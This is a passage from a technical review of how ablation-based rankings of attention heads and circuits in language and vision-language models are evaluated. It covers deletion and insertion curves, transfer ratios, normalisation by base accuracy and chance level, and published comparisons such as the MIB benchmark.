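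Schaumlöffel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively and measured object localisation. Removing the heads that ranked highest for classification still severely impaired localisation. They conclude that the model identifies an object before locating it, so localisation depends on identification.

General damage to the model would produce the same result. The control was a group of heads with mediation scores near zero, not matched by layer. In the LLaVA models, most of the high-scoring heads were in layers 11 to 16, and nearly all heads in other layers scored close to zero. The control therefore cannot rule out that layers 11 to 16 matter for any question about an image. Perturbing random heads from the same layers would test this, and so would using a task without images.

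Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used a fuller design with two rankings, one for each of two tasks. The tasks were object localisation and saying how two objects are arranged, for example whether one is to the left of the other. Performance on each task fell most when they removed the heads from that task's ranking, which is evidence that the rankings are partly task-specific. But removing the heads for object localisation also made the judgements about arrangement considerably worse.

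The model is unlikely to have failed at arrangement because it could no longer draw exact boxes. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues blanked out the part of the image that showed the first object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at locating that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy on arrangement fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. The heads for object localisation must therefore contribute something else that both tasks need. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a rough representation of where objects are, but their controls (heads with scores near zero and heads with negative scores) do not rule out a more general role.

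### A ratio of two areas

Cross-task results are easier to compare if a single number measures how well a ranking for one task works on another. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a ratio of areas for this in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons, then tested the reports in two settings, with the neuron's natural activation and with a value the researchers had inserted. For each setting, they ranked the attention heads by how much the accuracy of the reports fell without them.

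They removed up to 30 heads in each order and measured the area between the curve and the line for no loss, so a larger area means more damage. If $D_B(A)$ is the damage to task B under the ranking for task A, the transfer ratio is

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{D_B(A)}{\max\left[D_B(A),\, D_B(B)\right]}$$

A ratio of 1 means the ranking for A damages B at least as much as B's own ranking does. The ratio can differ between the two directions. Tang and colleagues found that the ranking for natural activations transferred better to inserted values than the other way round. They interpret this to mean the heads for inserted values carry some, but not all, of the natural signal.

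The maximum in the denominator caps the ratio at 1, which hides cases where the other task's ranking does more damage than the task's own ranking. Such a case would suggest that the task's own ranking is poor.

The ratio also has no fixed value for chance, since random removal does damage too. In the five-head example, the area over the curve was 60 for ranking A and 37 for a random order, so a random ranking would have a transfer ratio of 0.62. The problem is smaller if the experimenter removes only a few heads from a large model, where random removal may do little. Otherwise, subtracting the random area from both rankings' areas gives a more informative ratio:

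$$T'_{A \to B} = \frac{D_B(A) - D_B(\text{random})}{D_B(B) - D_B(\text{random})}$$

The corrected ratio averages about 0 for a ranking that does no better than chance on the new task. It is stable only when B's own ranking clearly beats random removal, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

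## Which ranking methods score best in published comparisons?

In most published comparisons, rankings based on interventions or on effects on the output place the important components earlier than rankings based on attention. But the gap varies with the model and the task, and attention-based rankings sometimes do better. In several comparisons, the researchers were testing their own method.

### Five rankings in 17 models

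Pinier and colleagues compared five rankings of attention heads in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model completed abstract patterns such as AAABAAA in 200 multiple-choice questions. The researchers cumulatively set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the resulting accuracy with the average accuracy for five random orders.

The five rankings used different scores:

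- The patching score estimates how much a head's normal output raises the probability of the correct answer in a corrupted prompt. The top heads are the model's function-vector heads.
- The concept score measures whether a head's outputs are similar for questions with the same pattern, regardless of whether the questions use English words, German words or symbols.
- The brain score measures whether the patterns that look alike in a head's outputs also look alike in recordings of people's brain activity.
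- The repetition score measures how closely a head's attention matches a profile that favours repeated symbols.
- The novelty score does the same for a profile that favours the odd symbol out.

| Ranking | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal (points) | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Brain | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Repetition | 11.2 | 15.5% |
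| Novelty | at most 0.3 | – |

These are the peaks of curves averaged over all 17 models. Over the first 30% of heads removed, following the patching or concept ranking did more damage than random removal in every model, and following the brain ranking did so in 15.

The brain ranking's success is a little surprising, because brain scores and patching scores were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.017). The choice of layers could explain part of this success, because the random orders were not matched by layer.

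The patching ranking's lead is harder to dismiss because its score comes from restoring average outputs in corrupted prompts with open-ended answers, whereas the test zeroes outputs in intact multiple-choice prompts. Pinier and colleagues also had no patching method of their own to promote. The score closest to their own work was the concept score, which resembles one from an earlier paper by three of them, and it came second.

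For most of the models, the patching scores are gradient-based estimates. In Llama-3.1-70B, these estimates and full activation patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads and about 91% of their top 150, but the rank correlation over all 5,120 heads was only 0.60. The estimates are therefore a good substitute for full patching near the start of the curve, but a less certain one for the area under the whole curve.

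### How a ranking can do worse than random

With 30% of the heads removed, models were on average 14 points more accurate when the heads were chosen by novelty ranking than when they were chosen at random. A ranking can do worse than random if it places the important heads low. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 heads matter. Removing 30 heads at random takes out three of the important ones on average, while removing the top 30 from a ranking that puts all ten in its second half takes out none. A ranking that is reliably worse than random still carries information about importance, but it tends to rank important heads below unimportant ones.

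This information comes partly from the negative correlation (−0.83) between the novelty and repetition attention scores across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B. A ranking by novelty therefore puts the repetition heads late in the order, and removing those heads does more damage than removing random ones.

The layers may matter as well. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues found that removing the 130 heads with the highest repetition scores lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while removing 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers lowered it by 15 points. This reverses the main result, in which removing repetition heads did more damage. The full novelty ranking may look harmless partly because it starts with heads in less important layers. The experiment covers only one model and one set size, so it cannot settle the question, and Pinier and colleagues recommend layer-matched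 controls for future work.

The result seems to extend beyond abstract patterns. On eight tasks that also included retrieval, prose and working out what a word refers to, removing heads by novelty rank did less damage than typical random removal on seven and about the same on the eighth. Removing the heads ranked highest by estimated effect on each task, however, sharply lowered performance.

A head can have a clear attention pattern and still contribute little, because every head has to attend to something, even if later layers make little use of its output. Function-vector heads also attended to the odd symbol in the patterns where it was the correct answer, so attention alone does not distinguish them from novelty heads.

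### Adding the head's output to the score

Gema and colleagues tested whether a ranking improves if the score includes an attention head's output. They compared their own method, LOCOS, with the copy score, which credits heads for attending to the word the model is about to produce. They tested both on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families, using 800 NoLiMa questions that they had not used for scoring. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

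The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. The table shows its score after the removal of the top heads in each ranking.

| Ranking | Top 5 removed | Top 50 removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy score, from word-for-word retrieval | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy score, from NoLiMa questions | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 at every size tested. Removing the copy score's top 50 heads did more damage, so the copy score carried some information about importance, but LOCOS did far better.

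Unlike the copy score, LOCOS measures the head's output and compares the evidence with the rest of the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gema and colleagues built a control that makes the same comparison using only attention weights. Removing the 50 heads that the control ranked highest lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. The control therefore closed more than half of the gap between LOCOS and the copy score on NoLiMa questions without using the heads' outputs.

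Whether adding the output helped also depended on the model. LOCOS did better in Qwen3-32B, where removing 50 heads left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the attention-only control. The two did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The control did better in Gemma-3-27B, with a score of 0.118 after 20 removals, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the output mainly makes the ranking more reliable across models.

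The LOCOS experiments removed heads in a way that suits the LOCOS score. They replaced a head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with a fixed average. The head then spread its attention almost evenly over the text and still output whatever it collected. For a head with a high LOCOS score, this removes most of the evidence's direct contribution to the answer, which is the main thing LOCOS measures.

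If LOCOS selects heads that push towards the right answer, disabling those heads must make the answer less likely, whether or not they retrieve anything. To address this possible circularity, Gema and colleagues also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the evidence. The model's score stayed near its starting value.

This control only partly addresses the objection. The paper's derivation shows that a head also gets a negative score if it reads the evidence and writes against the correct answer, and there is no reason to expect disabling such a head to hurt performance. A stricter control would use only heads with a large positive contribution from outside the evidence.

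LOCOS had a smaller lead on two other long-text benchmarks than on NoLiMa. Disabling its top 50 heads lowered scores the most in 6 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On MuSiQue, however, disabling heads chosen by the copy score lowered scores more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. The ablation experiments show an advantage over attention scores, but they did not include a patching ranking, so they can't show one over causal mediation.

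### An early rise or a larger area?

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that starts from the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct token and traces it back through the layers. The method scores every attention head and MLP neuron using one forward and one backward pass, without a corrupted prompt.

The score is the area from an insertion test minus the area from a deletion test, both run with zero ablation. An area of 100 corresponds to the intact model's probability for the correct token. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Known 1000, a set of factual statements to complete, and on the IOI task.

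| Ranking | Known 1000 | IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Size of the heads' activations | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Plain gradient | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

The differences between the methods come almost entirely from the insertion test. Every ranking except the random one had a deletion area below 1, because removing almost any informed choice of components destroyed the answer at once. Even the plain gradient had a deletion area of 0.00 on IOI, although its insertion area was only slightly better than that of a random ranking.

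On IOI, the simple ranking by activation size scored higher than the new method from Jantsch and colleagues. They defend their method by pointing to its curve, which rises much earlier than the others, to more than 140% of the intact model's probability for the answer, then declines as components that lower that probability return. They argue that the early rise shows the method finds the circuit precisely, and that the later decline is why the area under its curve is smaller than for the activation ranking.

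The early rise is relevant to localisation, which is a claim about small sets of components. But the return of opposing components cannot explain the whole shortfall. Jantsch and colleagues say, about another model, that large shares of the components dominate the area, as they do on a linear axis. On such an axis, a curve that rose almost immediately and then fell back to 100% would have an area above 100. The actual area is 87, so the curve must run below the intact model's probability for a long stretch. It has to return to 100% at the end, when every component is back, so some components that return late must help the model, and the ranking puts them too low.

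Jantsch and colleagues give two causes for the dip, both consistent with this. Their method scores effects on the correct answer's logit, so it misses components that help by lowering the logits of other answers. Its approximations may also be less accurate for the specialised IOI circuit. Both are weaknesses in the ranking, so the smaller area still counts against the method.

Results with other settings also suggest that a better order was possible. The method uses weights to balance different paths through the model. With equal weights, the IOI area was about 88. Changing only the weights within the MLPs raised it to 153, and the worst setting tested lowered it to 29. Jantsch and colleagues used equal weights in their main comparison, which is fairer than choosing the best setting for each task afterwards.

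The paper puts the early rise at around 0.001% of the components, which is four or five of the roughly 450,000 heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. That seems very few for a model with everything else set to zero. The figure may instead be a fraction of 0.001, or 0.1%, which would be about 450 components.

The winning baseline may have an advantage because it ranks only attention heads, and a head is a much larger part of the model than a neuron. If the test restores all 1,024 heads before any neurons, all of the model's attention is back within the first 0.2% of the axis. The baseline's high AUC would then be weak evidence that activation size identifies the right heads.

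The order of the methods also changed between models. On IOI, Layer-wise Target Propagation scored well above activation size in Llama-2-7B (127 to 91) and Qwen2.5-32B (127 to 76), but well below it in Qwen3-4B (55 to 82). In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had the larger insertion area on both tasks, although the curve for Layer-wise Target Propagation again rose earlier. Each result comes from a single run.

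### Circuit methods on a shared benchmark

The MIB benchmark applies the same prompts, replacement values and measure of circuit size to every method. Mueller and colleagues tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, on IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The table shows each method's average CMD score over 11 combinations of model and task, and includes only methods with scores for all 11. CMD measures the distance between the circuits and the full model, so lower is better.

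| Method | Average CMD | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients for edges, blended inputs | 0.07 | 0.00–0.22 |
| Attribution patching for edges | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 |
| Integrated gradients for edges, blended activations | 0.09 | 0.00–0.37 |
| Attribution patching for edges, scored with mean values | 0.19 | 0.04–0.29 |
| Integrated gradients for nodes | 0.32 | 0.18–0.67 |
| Attribution patching for nodes | 0.39 | 0.28–0.69 |
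| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.22–0.83 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.68–0.75 |

Information flow routes keeps an edge if the vector one component writes closely resembles the vector the next one reads. Apart from the random ranking, it is the only method in the table that does not estimate the effect of an intervention. It did better than random edges on average, but worse in 3 of the 11 combinations.

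The order at the top of the table is much less certain. Integrated gradients with blended inputs did better than plain attribution patching in four combinations and worse in three, and the two tied in the other four. Its better average depends on one combination, IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it scored 0.02 and attribution patching scored 0.15. Without that result, attribution patching would be slightly ahead. Mueller and colleagues report that the blended-inputs version also did best on average on CPR, which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the correct answer.

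The node methods scored much worse, partly because of how the benchmark measures circuit size. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, so a node circuit contains far fewer separately chosen parts than an edge circuit with the same number of edges. These results do not show that the node scores themselves are inaccurate.

Actually patching every edge, which is too slow for the larger models, gave mixed results. It had the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its gradient approximation scored 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples for patching than for the approximation, and because they measured each edge's effect separately, although the test removes many edges together. The approximation also treats edges separately, so the smaller number of examples seems the likelier reason for the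 gap.

Some combinations of task and model leave little room for improvement. For IOI in Gemma-2, for example, one gradient-based method already had a CMD of 0.04 in the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition. A higher place in that competition also does not necessarily mean a better ranking of edges, since one entry changed how circuits are assembled from the scored edges.

A shared benchmark makes it harder to tailor a test to one method, and MIB also keeps some of its test questions private. But MIB is not entirely independent of the methods, because Michael Hanna, the first author of the paper that introduced integrated gradients with blended inputs, also co-authored the benchmark.

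### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models and found that removing the function-vector heads did more damage. Their comparison is useful because they had discovered neither kind of head themselves. It also compares heads that researchers find by patching with heads known for a pattern of attention.

The order held under three kinds of ablation, so it is unlikely to depend on the replacement value. But the task, learning from examples in the prompt, favours the function-vector heads, because they were identified by a patching score that measures their effect on answers to such prompts. Induction heads might matter more in a test of continuing repeated text. The result is good evidence about which heads support learning from examples, but weaker evidence that patching would rank heads better on any task.

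### When the score resembles the test

Across these studies, rankings based on interventions or on effects on the output tend to score best. This is partly expected, because a perturbation test also measures how an intervention changes the output. In the extreme case, a researcher scores each head by how much performance falls when that head alone is ablated, then runs a deletion test with the same ablation and questions. No other ranking can then do better at the first step of the curve, because the top head is the one whose removal lowers performance most. Another ranking can do better from the second step on, because the effect of removing two heads together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

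Testing on new questions makes the comparison fairer, but a method still has an advantage if its scoring assumes the same ablation as the test. The MIB results give an idea of how large this advantage is. Two versions of attribution patching used the same gradients and differed only in the replacement values assumed in the scoring. The version with counterfactual values, which the benchmark also uses in its test, had an average CMD of 0.08, and the version with mean values had 0.19. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, partly because the counterfactual version was closer to the test.

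The order reversed in the test without ablation. In the model whose circuit the researchers had built in, the version with mean values separated the circuit's edges from the rest slightly better (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.73). This is a small difference in one artificial model, but it suggests that some of the larger gap in CMD came from the match between score and test.

The similarity between the score and the test probably does not explain the whole pattern. In the 17-model study, the two used different replacement values, different prompts and opposite directions of intervention, yet the patching ranking still had about twice the peak effect of the next-best ranking. A researcher who proposes a new score can test it under similar conditions by using a kind of ablation that was not used to design the score and including a patching ranking as a baseline.

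## How much of an AUC comes from the accuracy of the base model?

Base accuracy sets the scale of a raw AUC. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly can lose twice as many percentage points as one that answers 40%. Different rankings of the same model start from the same accuracy, so base accuracy cannot change how they compare with each other, but it can account for some or all of the difference in AUC between models.

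To separate the two influences, we can write the curve as the base accuracy $a_0$ times a relative curve $r(k)$, which gives the share of that accuracy the model still has after losing a share $k$ of its components:

$$a(k) = a_0\,r(k), \qquad \text{AUC} = a_0\int_0^1 r(k)\,dk = a_0 R$$

The relative curve starts at 1 for every model. Its area $R$ depends only on how early the accuracy falls, so $R$ is the part of the AUC that is relevant to localisation.

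### Two models with the same relative curve

In the five-head example, ranking A had an area of 20 and the model had a base accuracy of 80%, so $R$ is 0.25. Suppose a second model starts at 40% and, at every step, loses the same share of its accuracy as the first model did, both for ranking A and for random removal. Its curve for ranking A is 40, 15, 10, 5, 0 and 0.

| Score | 80% model | 40% model | Model that looks more localised |
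|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, ranking A | 20 | 10 | 40% model |
| Deletion area, random order | 43 | 21.5 | – |
| Gap between the two | 23 | 11.5 | 80% model |
| Insertion area, ranking A | 60 | 30 | 80% model |
| Deletion area divided by base accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |

The two models are equally localised, but the raw deletion area favours the weaker model, because a lower area is better and a weak model cannot have a high one. The insertion area favours the stronger model, because a higher area is better there. Subtracting the random curve does not remove this bias, because the gap between the two curves also grows with base accuracy.

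Base accuracy affects averages over several models. In the 17-model comparison of head rankings, it ranged from 25.0% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Pinier and colleagues averaged the gaps to random removal in percentage points, weighting each model equally. But a model that starts at 25% cannot lose more than 25 points, however good the ranking, so the strong models have more influence on the average peak of 42.6 points. The main conclusion does not depend on this, because removing heads by patching score did more damage than removing them by brain score in all 17 models.

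### The same pattern in vision-language models

Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiments on three vision-language models show how much base accuracy can contribute to a difference between models. They replaced the image tokens showing an object with an average token, then tested the models on object localisation and classification, the same two tasks as in their head rankings. This changes the input rather than the heads, but the arithmetic is the same. The last row for each task is calculated from their figures.

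| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation, intact input | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Localisation, object removed | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Loss in points | 29.4 | 39.6 | 61.4 |
| Share of accuracy kept | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| Classification, intact input | 58.1% | 65.3% | 83.3% |
| Classification, object removed | 19.4% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Loss in points | 38.7 | 33.9 | 50.1 |
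| Share of accuracy kept | 33% | 48% | 40% |

On localisation, InternVL lost about twice as many points as LLaVA-7B, almost entirely because it started with about twice the accuracy. All three models kept nearly the same share of their base accuracy, so the larger loss doesn't show that InternVL relies twice as heavily on the object's tokens.

The two models do not always lose equal shares of their accuracy. On classification, InternVL again lost more points than LLaVA-7B, but LLaVA-7B lost a larger share of its accuracy. The same reversal occurred for localisation on a second collection of images, where InternVL lost 59 points and LLaVA-7B lost 43, but InternVL kept 31% of its accuracy and LLaVA-7B kept only 18%. Dividing by base accuracy can therefore change which model appears to depend more on the object.

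Schaumlöffel and colleagues label the curves in their separate head-removal experiment with "normalized AUC" scores, but the paper gives no formula. They could have divided by base accuracy, subtracted a chance level, or only used an axis that runs from 0 to 1. The choice affects comparisons between the three models, but not comparisons of rankings within one model.

### When guessing sets the floor

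Dividing by base accuracy works if a ruined model scores zero, as it nearly does when it has to give the coordinates of a box. In a test with four options, a ruined model that guesses still scores about 25%. Removing components can then destroy only the accuracy above the chance level $c$, and the curve becomes

$$a(k) = c + (a_0 - c)\,r(k), \qquad \text{AUC} = c + (a_0 - c)R$$

Here $r(k)$ is the share of the above-chance accuracy that remains. Solving for $R$ gives the normalised AUC:

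$$R = \frac{\text{AUC} - c}{a_0 - c}$$

Suppose we test the two models from the example on multiple-choice questions with a chance level of 25%, and they have the same relative curve as before.

| Score for ranking A | 80% model | 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 38.75 | 28.75 |
| Area divided by base accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Area above chance divided by accuracy above chance | 0.25 | 0.25 |

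The raw area again favours the weaker model. Dividing by base accuracy now favours the stronger one, because correct guesses make up a larger share of the weaker model's accuracy and removing components doesn't eliminate them. Only the last row shows that the two models are equally localised.

The chance level can differ between versions of the same task. In an entity-binding task, a prompt lists several objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what one box contains. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) lists the accuracy of three models for different numbers of objects. The second column gives the chance level, which is the score for picking one of the listed objects at random.

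| Objects in the prompt | Guessing | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% |
| 3 | 33% | 37.4% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 22.6% | 98.2% | 95.0% |

GPT-2 answers half of the two-object questions correctly, which is no better than guessing, and Rai and colleagues leave it out of their entity-binding experiments. A deletion curve for Qwen can fall about 18 points before reaching the guessing level when there are two objects, and about 78 points when there are five. We would learn little about whether the same heads matter in both versions by comparing the two drops in points.

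But base accuracy does not explain every difference between versions. Rai and colleagues found a circuit in Qwen for questions about the first of eight objects in a prompt. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The model's accuracy was between 96% and 99% at the three positions for which they list it, so lower base accuracy is unlikely to be the cause.

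The right floor also depends on how researchers score the answers. Pinier and colleagues used four-option multiple-choice questions but counted an answer as correct only if the right word was the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary. A damaged model can then score below 25% by producing something that is not an option, and Llama-3.1-70B fell to zero. Zero is the better floor for their curves because subtracting 25% would make part of the normalised curve negative. However, a fall from 25% to zero shows that the model has lost the answer format, not the ability to choose the right option. Scoring only the four options would exclude that loss and bring the floor back to about 25%. Pinier and colleagues saved the scores for both analyses.

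### Small denominators

Normalising divides the area by the model's accuracy above chance, so it magnifies errors in the area when that accuracy is small. Suppose sampling noise shifts the measured area by up to 2 points in either direction. In the example with four options, the 80% model is 55 points above chance, so its normalised AUC shifts by up to 0.04. The 40% model is only 15 points above chance, so its normalised AUC shifts by up to 0.13 and could fall anywhere between 0.12 and 0.38.

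The normalised AUC becomes meaningless when the model is near chance level. The untuned Qwen2.5-3B answered 29.5% of Pinier and colleagues' questions correctly. If the floor were 25%, a 2-point error in the area would shift its normalised AUC by 0.44. The tuned version scored exactly 25.0%, so with that floor the formula would divide by zero. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is about 3 points, so even the untuned version's lead over guessing could be luck. Researchers should normalise only after checking that the intact model clearly beats guessing.

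Circuit faithfulness has the same weakness, because it divides by the full model's gain over the fully ablated model. When that gain is small, a circuit can appear to outperform the model by a wide margin even though the real difference is tiny. Suppose the ablated model has a logit difference of 0 and the circuit's is 0.3 higher than the full model's. Faithfulness is then 1.08 if the full model's logit difference is 4, but 2.5 if it is 0.2.

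A score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 even when the denominator is large. Rai and colleagues tested an addition circuit on the entity-binding task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured a faithfulness of −0.17, which means that the circuit did worse than the model with everything ablated. The full model solves the two-object version of the task 96% of the time, so its logit difference was probably large.

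With the MIB benchmark's counterfactual replacements, a fully ablated model behaves as if it had been given the counterfactual prompt, so a capable model will assign a higher probability to that prompt's answer than to the original answer. This makes the denominator larger than it would be if the ablated model assigned both answers equal probability, but only if the model can answer both prompts. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend analysing a model only if it performs well on both the original and the counterfactual prompts. GPT-2 small answered 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions, and their main comparison includes it only on IOI.

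The published figures also allow a rough check of whether normalised scores still follow base accuracy. Across the 11 combinations of model and task, base accuracy ranged from 71% to 100%. Its correlation with the CMD of integrated gradients with blended inputs, the best method on average, is almost zero (−0.06). In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, CMD was 0.01 on IOI, where the model's accuracy was 71%, and 0.22 on the harder science questions, where it was 79%. This is consistent with the normalisation removing the effect of base accuracy, as intended, but the evidence is weak because the 11 combinations come from only four models and exclude combinations with low accuracy, where problems are most likely.

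### Ceilings and other measures of performance

Even a correct normalisation relies on the assumption that equal damage removes an equal share of accuracy. This may not hold, because accuracy depends only on whether the right answer comes first, not on its margin over the other answers.

Suppose that in each of two models, the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 1. The average lead is 2 in one model and 0.84 in the other, which gives base accuracies of 98% and 80%. Removing a head lowers every lead by 1, so accuracy falls to 84% in the stronger model and 44% in the weaker one. The stronger model keeps 86% of its base accuracy and the weaker one keeps 55%, although the head contributed the same amount to the lead in both. A model with near-perfect accuracy, such as GPT-2 with 99.5% on the audit's copying task, can lose much of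 its lead before it makes mistakes.

The probability of the correct answer changes more smoothly, and its logarithm makes the base drop out through subtraction:

$$\ln p(k) = \ln p_0 + \ln r(k)$$

Log-probability falls by 0.69 nats whether the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2, so a researcher can compare average losses of log-probability without dividing by anything. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so a few questions with extreme losses can dominate the area. For example, a drop from 0.4 to 0.0004 is a loss of 6.9 nats, ten times the loss from halving the probability.

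A difference in logits has no upper or lower bound, and it can show damage before any answer changes. But its significance depends on the model. A drop of 1 removes the full model's entire lead if that lead is 1, but only a tenth of it if the lead is 10. Comparing models therefore still requires normalising the difference, as the faithfulness formula does.

Accuracy and log-probability can also rank two sets of components differently within one model. Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B and also measured the damage from removing random sets of 25 heads.

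| Heads removed | Loss of accuracy | Loss of log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | 5.5 points | 0.059 nats |
| 25 random heads, average of five sets | 3.8 points | 0.090 nats |

The repetition heads were more important than the random heads for accuracy but less important for log-probability. The accuracy result is uncertain because the accuracy loss for the five random sets ranged from 0 to 8.5 points. Still, the example shows why a paper should report both measures, especially when accuracy is close to its floor or ceiling.

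### Testing only questions the model gets right

Another way to remove base accuracy from the comparison is to keep only the questions that the intact model answers correctly. Every model then starts at 100%, so there is no need to divide. Mueller and colleagues do this in the second part of their benchmark, which is about finding specific variables inside a model. They drop every example where the model answers the original prompt or any of its counterfactuals incorrectly.

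But when models differ in ability, this gives each one a different test. Suppose a set contains 100 easy and 100 hard questions. In both models, removing the top heads eliminates half of the correct answers to easy questions and all of the correct answers to hard ones.

| | 80% model | 40% model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions correct before removal | 90 | 70 |
| Hard questions correct before removal | 70 | 10 |
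| Correct after removal | 45 | 35 |
| Share of correct answers kept | 28% | 44% |

The stronger model seems to depend more on its top heads only because more of its selected questions are hard. Using only the questions that both models get right would give them the same test, but the result would then apply mainly to easy questions and could change if the researchers added another model.

The common set can also be small. Schaumlöffel and colleagues kept only objects that a model named in the original image but not after they erased the object. The three models had 2,248 objects in common, about a third of the 6,403 in the filtered collection. This selection usefully excludes objects that a model can infer from the background, but the remaining objects may not be typical of the collection.

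Selecting only the questions a model answers correctly also includes its lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40% on average, so half of its correct answers are luck. Suppose an ablation has no effect on what the model knows but makes it guess again on the rest. Its accuracy on the selected questions falls from 100% to 62.5%, because only a quarter of the lucky answers are still correct. A model with a base accuracy of 80% has fewer lucky answers, so its accuracy falls only to about 94%. The weaker model therefore seems more fragile, even though neither has lost any knowledge.

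Random removals on the same questions would show part of this fall, since they also disturb the guesses. The experimenter can reduce the problem further by selecting questions that the model answers correctly with the options in several different orders. A deletion test on selected questions still cannot show that removing a harmful head corrects a wrong answer, because every answer starts out correct.

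### Normalising by the best and worst order

Even models with the same starting score and the same floor can have different maximum areas. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this for explanations that rank the words of an input. The paper uses the area over the deletion curve, so higher values are better. Its simplest example has two linear models with four inputs, and each model outputs the sum of its weights, which is 1.

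| | Weights, largest first | Area for the best order | Area for the worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out model | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated model | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The correct ranking scores 0.75 in one model and 0.90 in the other. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve for that model and input:

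$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The displayed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which must be a mistake, because the best order would then score 0.)

In one study of twelve text classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the highest possible score on short restaurant and business reviews was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. The researchers also found eleven papers at leading conferences that had compared such scores between models without normalising them.

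Edin and colleagues compared the orders before and after normalising with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99 for explanation methods and between 0.25 and 1.0 for models. A value of 0.25 means that normalising reversed the order of about three in every eight pairs. The order of the models changed more than the order of the methods in nine of the ten comparisons, though in one of these the difference was only 0.01.

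For a single model and input, normalising shifts and stretches every score in the same way, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that such a change cannot alter the order of the methods. The small changes that Edin and colleagues found probably arose when they averaged over inputs, because normalising gives more influence to inputs with a narrow range between their best and worst scores.

This method is hard to apply to attention heads because it needs so many runs of the model. Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest inputs, so Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders. With the smallest setting they recommend, the search needs about $5N^2$ runs for $N$ words. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that would be over 5 million runs for each question.

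This normalisation also removes information about how concentrated the effect is. In the example with two linear models, the correct ranking scores 1 in both after normalising, although one model depends mainly on a single input and the other on several. That is the right result for judging whether a ranking puts components in the correct order, but a claim of localisation is partly a claim that a few components carry most of the effect. Normalising by base accuracy and chance level preserves the difference between the two models.

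### Which comparisons are safe?

Comparing rankings by their raw areas is safe when the model, questions, ablation and performance measure are the same. Comparisons between models or tasks need more care, and even a single model's base accuracy can vary with the format of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B completed 91.5% of Pinier and colleagues' English patterns correctly with open-ended answers, but only 62.5% with multiple choice. On symbol patterns, adding the usual chat format to the prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy from 33.5% to 80.5%. Such changes in the prompt would alter the raw area even if the relative importance of the heads stayed the same.

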